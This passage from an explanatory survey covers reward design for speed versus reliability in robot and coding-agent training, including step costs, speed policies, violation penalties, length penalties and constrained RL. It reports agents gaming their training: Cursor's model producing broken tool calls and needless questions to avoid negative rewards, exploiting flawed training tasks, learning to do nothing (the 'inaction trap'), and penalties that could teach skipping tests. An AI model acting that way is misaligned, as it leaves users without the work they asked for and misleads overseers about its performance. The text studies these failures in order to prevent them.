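A step cost can also work well, as it did for Physical Intelligence's robots. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) gives the robot a reward of −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a successful run and a large penalty at the end of a failed one, with no discount. People judge whether each run succeeded.

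A separate model, the value function, uses the camera images to predict how many steps remain until success. Suppose it predicts 100 steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The robot has made 20 steps of progress in 10, so those actions have an advantage of +10. If the robot instead drops a cup and the prediction rises to 150, the advantage is −60. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) gives the example of a robot that struggles to fit a part into an espresso machine because it picked the part up at the wrong angle. With a good value function, the grasp gets a low advantage, even though the failure came later.

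The robot's policy then learns to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, each labeled as having a positive or negative advantage. Corrections from human operators are always labeled positive. In use, the robot receives the positive label, so it imitates the better actions. Because lost time lowers the advantage, the policy can learn to avoid slow actions as well as mistaken ones.

Amin and colleagues compared this method with a version of the model that had learned each task from demonstrations but hadn't practised it. On two of the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled throughput and roughly halved failures. On an easier laundry task, the first round of practice raised the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly made the robot faster. In box assembly, throughput fell after the first round, then rose to twice its original level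 after the second.

Speed and reliability therefore improved together, but part of the gain in success probably came from finishing within the time limit, as it did for the sped-up robots on RoboLab. A robot had 200 seconds to make an espresso and 600 to assemble a box, and most box assembly failures happened because time ran out.

How much faster the robots moved is also unclear. If failures fell from 20% to 10%, each attempt would have to be about 1.8 times as fast for throughput to double. But according to Physical Intelligence's announcement, the success rate for espresso more than doubled, which could double throughput with no increase in speed. Such a rise in the success rate would also mean failures fell by much more than half, so the two accounts may use different baselines.

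The robots also gained new data and, in some tasks, human corrections, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the time penalty. A different training method that used the same data produced slower policies, which suggests that the advantage labels helped.

### Learning when to slow down

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SPEEDTUNING*, leave a robot's original policy unchanged and train a second one to control its speed. The original policy, which learned from demonstrations, proposes a short sequence of movements. The speed policy looks at the cameras and joint positions and chooses how many times faster to carry them out. At each step, its reward is

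*αv*^β + success reward,

where *v* is the chosen speed, *α* is the weight on speed, and the success reward is 1 if the robot has just completed the task and 0 otherwise.

The exponent *β* matters because a faster run has fewer steps in which to collect the speed reward. If a task takes *L* steps at normal speed and ends when the robot finishes, it takes *L*/*v* steps at speed *v*, and the speed rewards add up to *αLv*^(β − 1). This total is the same at every speed when *β* = 1 and rises in proportion to speed when *β* = 2, which may explain why Yuan and colleagues got the best results with *β* = 2. The robot earns the speed reward even in runs that fail, and with a larger exponent it put speed ahead of finishing the task.

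On six tasks, three of them on a real robot, SpeedTuning made the original policy more than 2.4 times as fast. Speeding up every movement equally never gave as good a combination of speed and success. When pouring almonds, the robot took 200 steps instead of 500. It opened the lid and picked up the container quickly, then slowed down to pour. Without camera images, the policy that set the speed still chose high speeds but succeeded much less often, because it couldn't detect when to slow down.

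The results on the real robot come from only 20 runs per task. Yuan and colleagues stopped training on the robot before the policy had finished improving, which they suggest may explain its slightly lower success rates.

Robots can gain more speed when their demonstrations are very slow. *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human* (Li, Jain et al., 2025) studied demonstrations limited by the controls, such as a joystick that moves an arm in only a few directions at a time. The robot learned to estimate how close each situation was to the goal, then looked for shorter routes to it. It completed a pick-and-place task in 12 seconds, compared with 100 for a robot that copied the demonstrations. Much of the original time came from the awkward controls, so the robot could save that time without taking less care.

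### Penalising bad steps without teaching inaction

A penalty on every step discourages useful steps as well as wasted ones. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) instead penalises actions that a program can recognise as bad, such as destructively deleting files or changing a file before reading it. The agent still earns a reward for completing the task, and it gets a small credit for the correct alternative, such as reading the file first.

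The experiment used command-line tasks and a small model, Qwen3-4B. Agents rewarded only for the outcome averaged 3.71 violations per run, compared with 0.66 for agents that also received the penalties. The penalised agents also carried out more useful actions, about 13 per run compared with 4, so inactivity doesn't explain their lower violation count. But both groups completed only about a tenth of the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether a capable agent would keep its success rate when trained with the penalties.

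In a theorem-proving test, an agent that was penalised for errors but not rewarded for success learned to stop trying, and its success rate fell to about zero in all three training runs. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. They warn against penalising "unproductive" steps, because the easiest way for an agent to avoid them is to do nothing. In another test, penalising every step made learning less efficient.

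Penalties can lead to inaction even when the agent is rewarded for success. On airline customer-service tasks, general rules such as "confirm before calling" taught the agent to avoid risky but necessary actions. More specific rules prevented this but didn't beat a reward for the outcome alone. When the model judged its own compliance, its average reward fell to zero.

Li and Shi's method can also encourage software testing. In one experiment, the agent earned credit for running tests and lost points for untested edits. It ran tests several times as often, and untested edits became rare. Part of this change follows directly from the credit for running tests. The 8-billion-parameter model still fixed essentially none of the bugs, and more testing is useful only if the agent can act on the results.

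### Fast models for searching and finding bugs

Pan and colleagues at Cognition trained SWE-grep, a fast code-search model, by rewarding only the accuracy of its results, with no penalty for time. They limited it to four turns, with up to eight parallel searches in each. Allowing eight parallel searches instead of four had let them cut the number of turns from six to four with no loss of performance. The model learned to run more searches in parallel without being rewarded for it, although small models sometimes repeated the same search to fill their quota.

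Cognition reports that SWE-grep matches the strongest general models at finding relevant code in about a tenth of the time. A coding agent that used it on a set of difficult repairs solved as many tasks as before and finished much sooner. Search is a good place to save time because it doesn't change the project, and the main agent can search again if something is missing.

Rushing is riskier when looking for bugs, because a missed bug may reach customers. In *Introducing SWE-Check*, Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained a model to report bugs in code changes. They trained it mostly for accuracy alone, then added a shorter phase that penalized delay. The penalty was based on how long early users waited before switching to something else. If 30% of them had switched within 20 seconds, a 20-second run would receive a penalty of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

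When Cognition rewarded accuracy and speed together from the start, the model tended to learn a fast but shallow analysis that missed real bugs. With separate phases, the model first learned to find bugs, then learned to find them with less text and more parallel searches. In the second phase, it initially got faster with little loss of accuracy, but further training for speed made it noticeably less accurate. Cognition chose when to stop based on how people used the product.

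SWE-check was about ten times as fast as the strongest general models. It matched Claude Opus 4.6 on bugs like those in its training data, but scored 0.29 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, on bugs from Cognition's own code. A fast specialized model may therefore seem as good as a slower general one until it is tested on unfamiliar work. The penalty is also based only on how soon users leave, not on how much harm a missed bug would do.

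### Length penalties in Cursor's models

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model trained to answer easy requests quickly and spend longer on hard ones. The reward includes a penalty for the length of each run:

penalty(*x*) = ((1 + *kx*)^(1 − *q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*)).

Here *x* combines the amount of thinking and other text, the number of tool calls and the number of turns, while *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. The penalty always rises with *x*, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. If *k* is 1 and *q* is ½, the hundredth unit adds about a tenth as much as the first. An unnecessary search therefore adds a larger penalty in a short task than in a long one. But the formula measures length rather than difficulty, so an agent that has already wasted an hour on an easy task also incurs little extra penalty for continuing.

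Cursor reports that the model learned efficient habits from the penalty, such as making several tool calls at once. The model also scored 61.3% on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 44.2% for the previous version. But Cursor changed much else in the training and doesn't compare the model with one trained without the penalty, so we can't tell from these results how the penalty affected accuracy or testing. Running a test could increase *x* twice, once for the tool call and once for the text the test prints, so the penalty could discourage tests that don't make success much more likely.

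The way training compares attempts can strengthen that incentive. Many methods run a group of attempts at the same task and score each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Some then divide that score by the spread of rewards within the group. If every attempt is correct, the rewards differ only because of length, and the division makes a tiny difference in length affect training as much as the difference between success and failure. Cursor leaves out the division for this reason.

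For example, suppose a final test would catch an error in 2% of attempts, and training compares eight attempts at a time. About 85% of groups then contain no such error. In those groups, skipping the test only makes an attempt shorter, so dividing by the spread could teach the agent to skip it almost regardless of how harmful the rare errors are.

Cursor has also trained its models on how people use them. For Composer 1.5, this cut delay by 10.3%, increased the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%. Like users' ratings, these measures would miss bugs that nobody noticed.

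Training on live use also taught the model to avoid acting. According to a summary on daily.dev, it learned to produce broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards and to ask unnecessary questions instead of editing code. In the logs, those questions could be mistaken for caution.

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 the same way. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the model ranked third on an independent index of coding agents and second on time per task. Cursor also found that the model exploited flaws in some of the artificial tasks used to train it, so passing tests is an imperfect reward even when the agent runs them.

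### Four designs

**A fixed time penalty** is the easiest design to build, and Amin and colleagues use it. It suits a product whose users all value time about equally, but an agent trained with it can learn to fail quickly or cut its safety margins.

**A penalty only on successful runs** gives the agent no reward for failing sooner. Discounting works this way when the only reward is for success, and it can still favor an unreliable agent, as the exchange of 12 points for 13 steps shows. The designer has to limit the deduction. If success is worth 1 and each step subtracts 0.01, a success after 150 steps scores −0.5, which is worse than a failure at 0. The agent also has no reason to abandon a hopeless task, because time spent on failed runs isn't penalized.

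Training can also use **a cap on violations**, similar to the risk caps used in planning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) describes the standard form, in which training maximises reward while keeping the expected level of violations below a threshold. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated tests, violations include collisions and breaking a speed limit.

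A common way to enforce the cap is to subtract a penalty for violations from the reward. The penalty is multiplied by a number *λ*, called a Lagrange multiplier, which rises when the agent exceeds the cap and falls when it doesn't, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right multiplier. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) raises *λ* by 0.01 after a run that exceeds the cap and lowers it by 0.01 after any other run. Because the two changes are equal, *λ* can settle at a level where half of all runs exceed the cap. To hold that share at 1%, each increase would have to be 99 times as large as each decrease.

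The effect of a safety limit also depends on what counts as a violation. *SafeExplorer* (2026) counts one violation each time a simulated robot falls and sets the limit at 0.05 per run, or about one fall in 20 runs. Running out of time is not a violation, so a robot that stood still would stay within the limit, and only the task reward encourages it to move.

A cap on average cost can also allow rare, severe violations. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such a cap doesn't guarantee that any particular run stays within the limit. An average cost of 0.01 could mean one violation of cost 1 in every 100 runs, or one of cost 100 in every 10,000.

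**A policy conditioned on a requested speed** lets the user choose between a fast run and a careful one. SpeedTuning and SWE-check, by contrast, fix the balance during training. Developers could train such a policy on recorded runs labeled with how long they took, much as Amin and colleagues label actions by advantage. The main risk is that if the fastest recorded runs were mostly easy tasks that needed no checks, a request for speed might make the agent skip checks on hard tasks too.

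### Testing the trained agents

Developers should test agents with time budgets absent from training. For example, an agent trained with limits of 2, 5 and 20 minutes could be tested at 3, 10 and 60. If the agent accepts a requested speed, the time it takes should follow the request, and its success rate shouldn't fall suddenly at an unfamiliar setting. If it was trained with a fixed time penalty, the test should include long but solvable tasks to show whether it gives up too soon. If the penalty applied only to successful runs, the test should include impossible tasks to measure how long the agent keeps trying. Developers should also record how often coding agents skip testing their code at each budget.

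Rare, serious failures need a separate test. A robot that succeeds in all 20 trials could still have a true failure rate as high as 14%. Developers can learn more by creating dangerous conditions on purpose, as Hao did by enlarging the pillars. A test for a coding agent could include an outdated backup or a folder whose name wrongly suggests that it holds only temporary files. For an agent trained under a cap, developers should report the worst runs as well as the average. They should also repeat the test on new kinds of tasks, because *λ* changes only during training and can't correct the agent if conditions change later.

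Developers could test whether an agent slows down when the stakes rise by giving it pairs of tasks that differ only in the harm a mistake would do. In one task, the agent might have to delete a table from a disposable copy of a database, and in the other, from the live database, with no backup. A careful agent would check more before deleting the live table.

If training scores all failures the same, an agent is unlikely to learn to slow down more when a failure would do more damage. SpeedTuning gives the same reward for success whatever damage a failure would do. Its robot slows down to pour almonds because a spill would make the task fail, but the reward gives it no reason to slow down more to pour boiling water next to a person. Training would need to include failures that do different amounts of damage, along with clues that let the agent tell them apart.

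Developers should give an agent that accepts a requested speed both versions of each task, one with a disposable copy of a table and one with the live table, at both fast and careful settings. At the fast setting, the agent could reasonably delete the copy without a second look. If it also deletes the live table without checking, developers would need to enforce that check in the harness, outside the model.
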